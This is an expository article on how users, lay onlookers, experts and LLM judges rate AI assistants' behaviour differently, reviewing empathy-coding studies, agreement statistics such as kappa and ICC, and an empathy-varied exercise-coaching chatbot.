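# When users and expert observers judge an AI assistant's behaviour differently

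## Expressed behaviour, perceived behaviour and who does the judging

An AI assistant is a program, now nearly always built on a large language model, that people converse with in ordinary language. Its developers usually want it to behave in a particular way, such as warmly or without flattery, and they have methods for checking whether it does. Users form their own impressions, which can be quite different from the developers' findings. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise more, and instructed one version not to respond empathetically. The researchers found its lack of empathy obvious, but some of the people it coached rated it the most empathetic of the three.

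### Intended, expressed and perceived behaviour

*Intended behaviour* is what the designers meant the assistant to do, which here is to coach without empathy. *Expressed behaviour* is what the assistant's messages contain, as determined by a stated coding scheme, a benchmark or a trained judge. *Perceived behaviour* is what a person reports the assistant did or was like.

An assistant instructed to be cold may keep consoling people, or it may write cold messages that people still describe as warm. Users' ratings alone can't show whether the instruction failed or people misperceived the messages. If people rate a "warm" assistant and a "neutral" one alike, the warm assistant's messages may not have been any warmer, or they may have been and people didn't notice. Li and colleagues had this worry about their own design, so they had another language model score the transcripts for empathy.

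Experimenters use the term *manipulation check* for two different tests. They can examine the assistant's messages for warmth, which checks expressed behaviour, or ask participants how warm the assistant was, which checks perceived behaviour. An assistant that passes the first test may still not seem warm to participants.

Both perceived and expressed behaviour involve interpretation. Perceived behaviour is what a person reports, so it misses any reaction to the assistant's tone that the person doesn't mention. Expressed behaviour depends on how a person or program reads the messages, and the quality of those readings varies a good deal.

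### What "verified" can mean

The easiest but weakest check is for the researchers to read the messages themselves. This catches obvious failures, but the researchers wrote the instructions, usually know which version produced which message, and want the experiment to have worked. This check also doesn't measure how far a second reader would agree with them.

Trained coders working from a written scheme do better, because two of them can code the same messages separately and compare their results. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a scheme for replies to people in distress. It lists nine behaviours, including calling the person's feelings understandable and agreeing with the person's account of why something happened. For each behaviour, the coder first decides whether it is present and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4.

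A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule. Researchers can repeat it exactly and cover thousands of cases, but it tests only the inputs it contains. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) objected that almost all benchmarks score a finished output without involving a person. They recorded 1,015 interactions between people and four language models on five tasks, and found that the models that did better on non-interactive measures were not always better to work with. A good benchmark score therefore shows how an assistant behaves on the benchmark's inputs, but not how it behaves late in a long, rambling conversation.

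Then there is the LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations against written instructions. It scales as well as a benchmark and can read real conversations, but its authority is borrowed: it is worth as much as its agreement with people who know the behaviour. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, measured that agreement. They took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a trouble and another offers support, and had three experts, a pool of crowd workers and several language models answer the same 21 questions about them. Their yardstick was Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement that chance would give and 1 is perfect (the arithmetic comes below). The median kappa between experts was 0.58. Between the experts and the LLM judge it was 0.60, and between the experts and the crowd 0.33.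 (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the 21 values it tabulates is 0.33.)

On this evidence, an LLM judge is about as good as one more expert, but agreement varied widely around the medians. Experts agreed well on features visible in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or questions that explore the person's experience (0.76), and poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). The LLM judge mostly did well where the experts did well. One exception was whether the supporter *dismissed* the other person's emotions, where the judge scored only 0.17 while pairs of experts reached moderate agreement (0.35 to 0.51). Validating a judge on "empathy" in general therefore doesn't show that it can detect dismissiveness.

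An LLM judge's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is compared with. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* (Xu and Jiang, 2024) reports an earlier and less encouraging result, in which GPT-4 labelled the empathy in support exchanges from Reddit and matched the dataset's own labels only 65% of the time. Those labels came from crowd workers with an hour's training. When Kumar and colleagues had experts recode a sample from the same dataset, the experts agreed with the crowd's labels at kappas from 0.37 to 0.70. On two of the three questions, the experts agreed more closely with Kumar and colleagues' newer LLM judge than with the crowd. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors were therefore probably mistakes in the crowd's labels.

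### User or onlooker, expert or lay

Here, a *user* is someone who took part in the conversation being judged, and an *onlooker* is someone who judges it from a record. Either may be trained or untrained in the behaviour being judged.

| | No training in the behaviour | Training in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | A member of the public rating their own chat | A clinician rating a chat that they held themselves |
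| **Onlooker** | A *lay rater*, often a paid crowd worker, reading a transcript | An *expert observer*, such as a clinician coding a transcript |

"Users versus experts" nearly always means the top left cell against the bottom right. That comparison changes two things at once, and a gap between the two groups could come from either. Suppose, to invent some figures, that users give a set of conversations an average of 4.4 out of 5 for empathy and expert observers give the same conversations 3.0. Adding a group of lay raters splits the gap of 1.4:

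$$\text{users} - \text{experts} = (\text{users} - \text{lay raters}) + (\text{lay raters} - \text{experts})$$

If the lay raters average 4.1, then 0.3 of the gap is associated with taking part in the conversation and 1.1 with expertise. If they average 3.2, nearly all of the gap is associated with taking part. This split assumes that expertise affects ratings equally whether the rater takes part in the conversation or only reads it. Testing that assumption requires the fourth group, clinicians who chat with the assistant themselves.

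Most studies cover only part of the grid. Kumar and colleagues compared crowd workers with experts, but both groups were onlookers, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.58 concerns expertise (and perhaps effort) and doesn't show how taking part affects judgment. Lee and colleagues built their framework around the distinction between first-person and third-party judgment and did not include expertise as a separate dimension.

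Kumar and colleagues have a little evidence from the top row. For six of their questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they got. Lay raters agreed with these recipients at a median kappa of 0.33, and experts agreed with them at 0.11. Lay raters were therefore better stand-ins for the recipients than experts were, but still not good ones. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lay raters' agreement with recipients is partly accidental, because both groups may inflate their ratings out of politeness.

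An LLM judge always observes the conversation from outside. Whether its ratings belong with those of users or expert observers depends on its instructions and on which group's ratings they match more closely.

### Whether it is there and whether it was good

People can also disagree because they answered different questions. One may have judged whether a behaviour was present ("Did the assistant flatter you?"), while another evaluated the assistant ("How helpful was the assistant?"). An evaluation doesn't show whether the user noticed the behaviour. Two users may both give an assistant four out of five, even though one noticed the flattery and enjoyed it and the other noticed nothing. Chi and colleagues collect separate judgments of presence, strength and helpfulness.

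Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between *quality* (accuracy, fluency) and *preference* (enjoyment, satisfaction). They give the example of a reader who dislikes a kind of story but grants that it is well written. Quality in this sense is already an evaluation, whereas a clinician who codes a reply as agreeing with the user's version of a quarrel has not yet judged whether the reply is good or bad.

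Set users' satisfaction scores beside clinicians' codes, and participation, expertise and the question itself all differ between the two columns of numbers.

### Expressed and perceived empathy in customer-service chats

Xu and Jiang explicitly distinguished expressed from perceived empathy in a study of customer-service chats. The agents were human, and Xu and Jiang warn that the findings may change when one party is an AI. A researcher read 100 conversations and derived 16 "intents", or things an agent's message might do, such as ask for details, apologise, express sympathy or explain why the problem happened. Raters then looked at one message from each of 1,833 English conversations. They marked each intent as present or absent, and scored the message from 1 to 5 on four scales of perceived empathy (engagement, understanding, sympathy and helpfulness). They also scored satisfaction with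 the conversation as a whole.

Expressed and perceived behaviour were loosely related. Messages that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 on perceived sympathy, against 3.04 for messages that did not. The difference was much smaller for apologies (3.12 with one, 3.07 without). Satisfaction was only slightly higher when messages expressed sympathy (3.82 against 3.74, which is within the range of chance), presumably because customers with a missing refund want the refund. Satisfaction averaged 4.00 when messages explained why the problem had happened and 3.73 when they did not, but perceived sympathy was no higher with an explanation.

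But no customer supplied any of these numbers. The items on the perceived scales began "If I were the customer", and raters on an internal annotation platform answered them, so the word "perceived" in a paper's title or tables doesn't guarantee that anyone asked the person receiving the messages. Xu and Jiang acknowledge that third parties may misjudge what a customer perceived, and add that customers' own feedback has biases too. That is fair, but the whole study still belongs in the onlooker row of the grid, because it relates an onlooker's account of what a message does to the same onlooker's guess at how the customer would perceive it. A rater who liked an agent could have scored both generously, which would make the link look stronger than the real one between an agent's words and a customer's feelings.

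### Measuring agreement

In Xu and Jiang's study, the two raters for each conversation agreed on 90% of their judgments, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.615. The figures differ because many of the intents were rare. For example, both raters saw an explanation of the problem in just 62 of the 1,833 messages. Two people who answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they aren't judging carefully.

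In a hypothetical example, an expert and a user each read the same 100 replies and judge whether each reply shows a particular behaviour, such as flattery.

| | User sees it | User does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert sees it** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Expert does not** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 replies, so the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.80. Now suppose that each had scattered the same number of yeses and noes at random. They would both say yes with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and both say no with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, so the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.675. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula for Cohen's kappa:

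$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.675}{1 - 0.675} \approx 0.38$$

The pair achieved 38% of the agreement available beyond chance. A user who never noticed the behaviour and answered "no" for all 100 replies would agree with this expert on 75 of them but have a kappa of 0.

A kappa of 0.38 is "fair" on a widely used scale, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". In a 2012 guide for health researchers, McHugh argues that these labels are far too generous and calls anything below 0.60 inadequate. But McHugh also acknowledges that kappa can understate agreement, because it estimates chance as though raters were guessing on every item, which trained raters don't do. In one comparison of human and automated inspection of blood samples, agreement was 94.2% but kappa was 0.555. McHugh recommends reporting both percent agreement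 and kappa.

The experts' median kappa on empathy, 0.58, falls just short of McHugh's threshold. The comparison is rough because this is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. Kumar and colleagues use no absolute cut-off and judge everyone else against the agreement between experts. That seems sounder here, since users can't reasonably be expected to agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does. However, it means that "verified by experts" is a weaker assurance for behaviours on which experts agree less.

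Kappa comes out the same if the expert and the user swap places, but often we want to know how many of the cases the expert found the user also caught. That share is the *sensitivity*, here 10 of 25, or 40%. *Specificity* is the share of the expert's noes to which the user also said no, here 70 of 75, or 93%. So this user rarely reports the behaviour when the expert doesn't, but misses most of the cases the expert finds. The kappa of 0.38 doesn't show this pattern. Both measures come from medical screening, and Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns of misconceptions about them. One easy mistake is to read sensitivity as the share of the user's reports that the expert confirms. That share is the positive predictive value, here 10 of 15, or 67%. Chi and colleagues use sensitivity and specificity to compare lay raters with clinically trained ones.

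The rarity of a behaviour also affects agreement and kappa. If the user's sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the expert finds the behaviour in only 5 of 100 replies, agreement rises to 91% and kappa falls to 0.25. Chi and colleagues say that one reason to code presence separately from strength is that weighted kappa is unstable for rare behaviours.

Sensitivity and specificity treat the expert's judgement as correct, but experts can be wrong. *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation* lists an imperfect reference standard among known sources of bias in medical testing. If the expert had wrongly seen the behaviour in 5 of the 15 replies where the user saw nothing, the user's true sensitivity would be 10 of 20, or 50%.

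For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from error. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. The ICC has ten forms, which can give different results for the same scores. If an expert scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lay rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the form that measures consistency gives a perfect 1, because the lay rater is always exactly one point higher. The form that measures absolute agreement gives 0.77. This difference matters for empathy ratings, where Kumar and colleagues' crowd workers gave higher average scores than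 the experts on 18 of 21 questions. Averaging several raters' scores also raises the ICC, so the figure for a panel of five is a poor guide to the reliability of any one rater. A low ICC may mean only that the replies hardly differed, which is likely when they all come from the same polite assistant.

If users rate two versions of an assistant and the difference in average ratings is not statistically significant, this does not show that users could not tell the versions apart. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

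To support a claim of no meaningful difference, researchers must first state the smallest difference they would care about, such as 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of −0.3 or below and the other a difference of +0.3 or above. If both succeed, the versions are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie wholly between −0.3 and +0.3. An interval from −0.25 to 0.05 passes, but one from −0.6 to 0.4 is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no difference and a sizeable one. A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the bounds if the study is large enough to detect something too small to matter.

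Equivalence tests need a lot of people, especially when the bounds are narrow. Lakens calculates that an 80% chance of establishing equivalence between two groups that truly do not differ requires 70 people per group with bounds of 0.5 standard deviations either way, 191 with bounds of 0.3, and 1,713 with bounds of 0.1.

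## The same conversations rated by participants and by onlookers

When lay people rate their own conversations with a chatbot and other lay people rate the transcripts, a difference in ratings should come from having taken part, since neither group is trained. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, made this comparison at EPFL, a Swiss university. They started from 1,920 conversations that crowd workers had held with four chatbots in an earlier project. Each worker received an emotion and a description of a situation, and played a person in that situation for six turns. Half the situations were happy and half unhappy. The workers then rated how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive the chatbot was and how much sense it made, and gave the conversation one of three overall grades.

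In October 2023 Svikhnushina and Pu had new crowd workers read the transcripts and answer the same questions, with three workers for each conversation. The researchers rejected a quarter of the submissions because the workers had taken a suspicious amount of time or contradicted themselves.

The main results are F values, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation within them. If a condition makes no difference, F is about 1.

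| Possible influence on the judgment | F for participants | F for onlookers |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot it was | 257.92 | 85.12 |
| Happy or unhappy situation | 43.17 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots differing more in one kind of situation than the other | 9.80 | 1.43 |

All three effects were statistically significant in the participants' ratings, but only the first was significant in the onlookers' ratings, and there only one chatbot differed clearly from the rest. A developer with only the onlookers' ratings would have had no evidence that people reacted differently to the chatbots in happy and unhappy conversations.

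The participants were acting out a role, so they wrote half of the conversation and waited for the replies without having the problem under discussion. People with real troubles might differ from onlookers more than these participants did, but this study can't show that.

### Agreement about conversations and agreement about chatbots

Across individual conversations, the onlookers' ratings correlated with the participants' at only 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the transcripts, and its ratings correlated with the participants' at up to 0.58. When they averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlations with the participants' averages were much higher, at 0.97 for the human onlookers and 0.99 for GPT-4.

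The first pair of figures measures *dialogue-level* agreement, and the second measures *system-level* agreement. They can differ this much because a rating depends partly on the chatbot and partly on how that particular conversation went. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes nearly all of the effect of individual conversations.

Suppose that the choice of chatbot accounts for 20% of the variation in each group's ratings, that the groups agree perfectly about how good the chatbots are, and that their ratings are otherwise unrelated. The correlation across conversations is then 0.20. With 480 conversations per chatbot, the unrelated part of the variation in the averages shrinks from 0.80 to 0.80/480, and the correlation between averages becomes

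$$r = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80/480} \approx 0.99$$

These imaginary onlookers cannot tell which of a chatbot's conversations went well, yet their system-level agreement with participants is almost perfect. The real onlookers may have been similar. Judging by their F value, the choice of chatbot accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in their judgments, against 32% for participants. Those differences between chatbots would be enough to produce a correlation of about 0.2 between the two groups' ratings of individual dialogues.

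A developer choosing between two chatbots needs system-level agreement. Finding out which conversations went wrong, or whether a particular user felt understood, requires dialogue-level agreement, and a correlation of 0.32 is a poor basis for judging either.

The 0.97 correlation is weak evidence even about systems, because it covers only four chatbots. One chatbot that is much better or worse than the others can produce a high correlation by itself. If participants gave four chatbots averages of 2.5, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and onlookers gave them 2.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, the correlation would be 0.94, although the two groups ranked the last three in opposite orders. When Svikhnushina and Pu correlated the rank orders instead, the figure for human onlookers fell to 0.61, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Their p-values are consistent with eight data points, probably one average for happy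 situations and one for unhappy situations from each chatbot, but two averages from the same chatbot are hardly independent.

The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, and far more capable models have since replaced them. The gaps between the four chatbots were presumably wider than those between two versions of a current assistant, so onlookers might find today's systems harder to rank.

### Onlookers who disagree with one another

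The EPFL onlookers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their weak correlation with participants may therefore simply mean that many of them read carelessly or used the scales in their own ways. If one onlooker's reliability is 0.11, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.27, and a score that noisy can't be expected to correlate above 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) with anything. Relative to that limit, their correlation of 0.32 with participants looks less weak.

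GPT-4 took no part in the conversations either, so its result also implies that the transcripts must have held more information about the participants' reactions than the human onlookers extracted. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that reading a conversation is a poor substitute for having it, but their data suggest that the human onlookers were part of the problem. GPT-4 did have an advantage, since it worked from detailed instructions that the two researchers had developed earlier to approximate participants' ratings. Its correlation of 0.58 with those ratings also leaves about two thirds of their variation unexplained.

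One way to test the noise explanation is to make the onlookers agree with one another and see whether their ratings move closer to the users'. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, using conversations in which people look for information. Twenty-five people, rather than an AI, played the search assistant, looking things up and replying as a machine might. The 51 users, mostly students, brought their own questions and afterwards rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Nine onlookers, working in groups of three, then rated conversations from this collection as they thought the user would have.

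At first the onlookers agreed slightly less than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.13 for whole conversations. They then reconsidered their ratings, looked at each other's, and met to discuss the remaining differences, which brought kappa to 0.96. Yet their combined rating matched the user's exactly in only 33% of conversations at the start and in no more than 38% at any later stage, so noise in the onlookers' ratings does not fully explain the mismatch. High agreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that they have captured what users felt.

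The onlookers' majority opinion was also a weak predictor of the user's grade. When two onlookers initially gave the same grade and the third gave a different one, the user agreed with the pair 48% of the time and with the third onlooker 37% of the time.

Onlookers matched users more often on coarser questions. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised the initial match with users from 33% to 62%. Onlookers also did fairly well at comparisons. Given two conversations that the same user had rated differently, they initially ranked them in the same order as the user 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how Chu and colleagues combined the three ratings.

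How well onlookers agree also depends on what they are judging. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 annotations of 200 conversations about films, each annotation consisting of 18 ratings. They calculated the reliability of a single rater from three sources of variation:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

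The rater term covers some people being stricter than others, and the residual term everything else. Reliability was 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and only 0.12 for humanness. Averaging about five raters improved all of these, but humanness still reached only 0.41, against 0.69 for accuracy. (A simpler model in the same paper gives a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which is hard to square with these figures. Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.14 to 0.28, supports the higher ones.)

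Müller and colleagues used conversations in which one human recommended films to another, and had no ratings from either of them. Their results therefore show how much onlookers differ from each other, but not whether the average onlooker is right about what the person seeking a film experienced.

Agreement isn't always this low. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), 109 crowd workers rated 467 conversations with recommender chatbots, and alpha averaged 0.44. It was 0.61 for whether a reply was relevant and 0.38 for whether it was interesting. A reader can check relevance against the request, whereas interest depends on the reader. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed much more about practical advice than about whether a reply conveyed understanding.

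### What the transcript leaves out

Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the onlookers' differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them and explained their dissatisfaction in 21 of those. Length was the most common complaint, with eight users finding the answers too short and three too long. Two users complained that the replies came too slowly. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference in ratings mainly to patience with the length of answers. An onlooker can see how long an answer is, but doesn't need the information or have to find it in the text.

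Memory may also affect how people rate spoken conversations. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) studied 687 conversations that real users had held with a spoken agent and then rated. In-house annotators marked whether each of the agent's replies had a problem, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of these marks correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings but not with the users'. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users, who had only heard the replies, might have forgotten some of them, while annotators could reread them.

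That is plausible, but another possible reason is that the annotators supplied both the marks and the overall ratings. Someone who has just marked six replies as faulty is unlikely to give the conversation a five. A more direct test would be how closely the users' overall ratings matched the annotators', but Ghazarian and colleagues don't report this.

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, report the agreement between users and a researcher for another spoken agent, a chatbot their university had entered in an Amazon competition. They selected 100 conversations, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers also rated them. The kappa between researcher and users was 0.13. Grouping the ratings into "low" (1 or 2) and "high" (3 to 5) raised it only to 0.22, meaning they agreed on about 60 conversations, compared with 49 expected by chance.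 The researcher was also harsher, giving 56 low ratings and three fives, while the users gave 40 low ratings and 20 fives.

Finch and Choi's onlooker had worked on dialogue systems for more than three years, so the difference in ratings could reflect expertise as well as not taking part in the conversations. The comparison also rests on one person's judgment. Still, this onlooker was harsher than the users, while in Chu and colleagues' study, when onlookers and participants disagreed by a large margin, the onlookers were nearly always more lenient. A developer therefore can't convert onlookers' ratings into users' ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

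Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) studied stylistic similarity between speakers, which seems easy to see in a text. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, they collected 314 conversations between crowd workers and two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. The workers rated, among other things, how similar the system's style was to their own. Three onlookers rated each of 96 of the conversations in the same way.

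Users' and onlookers' ratings of similarity correlated at −0.28 for the emotional conversations and 0.01 for the factual ones, neither statistically significant. Numaya and colleagues discuss a conversation about preparing taxes in which the user rated the similarity at 2 and the onlookers averaged 4.33. The user was fairly formal at first, while the system said things like "Ah" and "huh", and the user gradually became more casual. Someone reading the whole transcript sees the two talking alike by the end, but the user may have remembered having to adjust.

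The figures support this explanation less than they appear to, though it is a good account of how taking part could change the judgment. The onlookers' agreement with each other about style was −0.07 for emotional conversations and 0.09 for factual ones, about what chance would give. An average of three such ratings is mostly noise and would fail to correlate with anything. The results show that a few onlookers' ratings can't stand in for the user's sense of a shared style, but they don't establish that users and onlookers each perceive style consistently and in different ways.

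### The halo effect

In Numaya and colleagues' study, users tended to like the systems whose style they rated as similar to their own. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.75 in emotional conversations and 0.67 in factual ones. The researchers take this as evidence that a similar style makes a good impression. But users who enjoyed a conversation for some other reason may also have rated everything about it highly, including its style. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, where a general impression of something affects how people judge its separate qualities.

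Two details fit the second reading. First, preference correlated about as strongly with two other qualities that users rated, which were empathy in the emotional conversations (0.74) and how engaging the system was in the factual ones (0.80). It correlated less strongly with the system's consistency (0.44 and 0.50). Second, the similarity ratings hardly followed the instructions the systems received. In the emotional conversations, GPT-4o averaged 3.59 for similarity when told to match the user's style, 3.60 when told to adopt a different one, and 2.61 with no instruction about style. In the factual conversations the averages fell in the intended order, but GPT-4o's ranged only from 3.71 to 3.86. Numaya and colleagues report no separate check that the instructions changed the systems' wording, so the expressed behaviour may have hardly differed and users may have perceived it accurately.

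Müller and colleagues found the same tendency among onlookers. Of their 18 qualities, 13 fell into three tight clusters. One consisted of satisfaction, trust, the intention to use the system again and the intention to buy something, and another included accuracy, ease of use and transparency. Müller and colleagues conclude that onlookers were largely reporting one overall impression of quality under several names. Humanness, rapport and three other qualities fell outside the clusters, but onlookers judged humanness and rapport least reliably, and noisy ratings correlate weakly with everything.

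High correlations don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. Someone who recommends the right film is both more accurate and more useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change one quality, hold the rest constant, and see whether ratings of the rest also change.

The halo effect makes it hard to tell whether users noticed a behaviour or liked it. A user who gives an assistant five out of five for empathy may have noticed empathetic replies, or may simply have been pleased with the conversation. Asking about more qualities doesn't help if users base all their answers on the same impression.

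### Usefulness to the person doing the task

In some studies, users and onlookers differ because only the users have to do something with the assistant's output. For example, in Lee and colleagues' 2022 study of people working with language models, 39 users corrected four models' summaries of news stories. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful, at 4.20 out of 5 compared with 3.40 for the smaller TextBabbage, and changed its summaries the least. Separate onlookers then rated a sample of the original summaries and preferred TextBabbage's on two of three criteria. They judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's.

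Lee and colleagues found that TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. A copied passage is bound to be consistent with its source, but it may still need a lot of work to become a good summary. One group judged how helpful a draft was to work from, while the other judged whether it was faithful to the article. The reversal is real, but it doesn't show that users and onlookers would disagree if both judged the same quality.

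Users can also be wrong about usefulness. Lee and colleagues had 350 people solve crosswords with a model's help. TextDavinci got the highest helpfulness ratings on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved the share of correct letters on only one, and on another its users did significantly worse. TextBabbage's users filled in the fewest correct letters overall (47%, against 55% to 63% with the other models), but they rated it more fluent and more enjoyable than two models whose users did better. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help, such as TextBabbage's answer that the United States won the 2018 football World Cup.

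Users know best whether the help felt useful, but the number of correct letters is better evidence of whether it actually helped. An onlooker would have learned more from checking the answer key for a few seconds than from reading the user's rating.

Lee and colleagues tested three variants of GPT-3 and a contemporary model, Jurassic-1. Like the EPFL chatbots, all four were superseded long ago, so which one performed best no longer matters. Current models make far fewer mistakes as crude as the one about the World Cup.

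*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from much newer models. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models on topics ranging from hobbies to money. For each reply, the participants answered a set of yes/no questions twice, once about what the model had done and once about what they would have wanted it to do. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then served as onlookers and tried to predict those answers from the transcripts.

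Every model predicted what the user said had happened more accurately (83% to 86%) than what the user had wanted (77% to 83%). The gap was modest, and answers to yes/no questions are easier to predict when most of them are the same. The models were much worse at predicting which of two replies the user preferred. The best was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models ranked the replies in an order that tended to go against the user's.

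So an onlooker may infer fairly well how a user would describe what an assistant did, but still predict poorly what that user would have liked. Human onlookers may be no better at predicting preferences. In a small pilot, three people predicted users' preferences in seven of the conversations, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%.

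## A fitness coach whose empathy users did not notice

Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and Sony, built their exercise coach to find out whether empathy on its own helps people become more active. Earlier coaching chatbots often combined empathy with other counselling techniques, so a good result could have come from either. The researchers designed three versions of the coach to differ only in empathy and had the same people use all three.

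### Three versions of one coach

All three versions ran on GPT-4o and talked to people over WhatsApp. In the first session, the coach asked about the person's routine, what stopped them exercising and why they wanted to change, then helped them make a plan. Every 48 hours after that, a text message prompted the person to start a short follow-up chat. The coach asked how they had been, whether they had done the planned exercise and how they had felt while doing it. It also asked about stress and offered a relaxation exercise if stress was high.

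The non-empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy. For the standard version, Li and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's own tendency to write sympathetically. The empathetic version was identical to the standard one in the first session but added a three-step "clinical empathy module" in the follow-ups.

First, a smaller model checked the user's message for any of eight kinds of "empathy opportunity", meaning a remark that invites an empathetic reply. For example, "I cried when I found out" openly expresses a negative feeling, while "I could have done better" implies a negative judgement of oneself. The model could guess up to three kinds, and the right one was among them 85.3% of the time. Next, the program drew one or two response strategies at random, giving more weight to those that human health coaches had used more often for such remarks, and added descriptions of them to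 GPT-4o's instructions for writing the reply.

The weights came from Rey Velasco, Demjén and Skinner (2024), in *Digital empathy in behaviour change interventions*. They recruited 11 coaches from a telehealth company to answer ten messages from women in a trial on preventing diabetes in pregnancy, and coded 88 replies. When a woman implied she had done well, the coaches mostly praised her (49 of 72 coded responses). When she implied she had done badly, the most common response was a question about the coaching, such as "Would you like us to review your goals together?" (15 of 38). Nobody asked the women which replies they found empathetic, so these counts show only how coaches tend to write.

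Li and colleagues started with 33 people who were inactive but wanted to change. Each person used three versions of the coach, one a week, and then repeated the cycle. Sixteen dropped out before trying every version, three filled in the forms irregularly and one had a faulty set-up. That left 13, ten of them women, aged 19 to 32. After each chat they reported their steps and rated the coach's advice, and once a week they rated the coach on qualities such as empathy.

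The coach's versions always cycled in the same order, so after the first week, users got the non-empathetic version right after a week with the empathetic one. Goodwill towards the empathetic version could have raised their ratings of the non-empathetic one.

### Coding the coaches' empathy with EPITOME

Li and colleagues checked the expressed behaviour with a coding scheme called EPITOME. Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists for replies to posts on peer-support forums, and described it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Coders score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three components. The examples below are replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

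| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| *Emotional reaction*: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| *Interpretation*: communicating an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| *Exploration*: asking about feelings or experiences the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

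A reply that only gives advice scores 0 on all three. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowd workers by phone and on practice posts. The workers then coded 10,143 replies, with an average kappa of 0.69 between pairs. Sharma and colleagues note that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from what the person seeking support perceives, and that asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and ethically risky.

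Li and colleagues had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply the scheme to 237 conversations. It scored the non-empathetic coach significantly lower on all three components, but didn't reliably distinguish the standard coach from the empathetic one. The check supports the contrast between the non-empathetic coach and the other two, but provides little evidence that the clinical module made the empathetic coach any warmer than GPT-4o already was.

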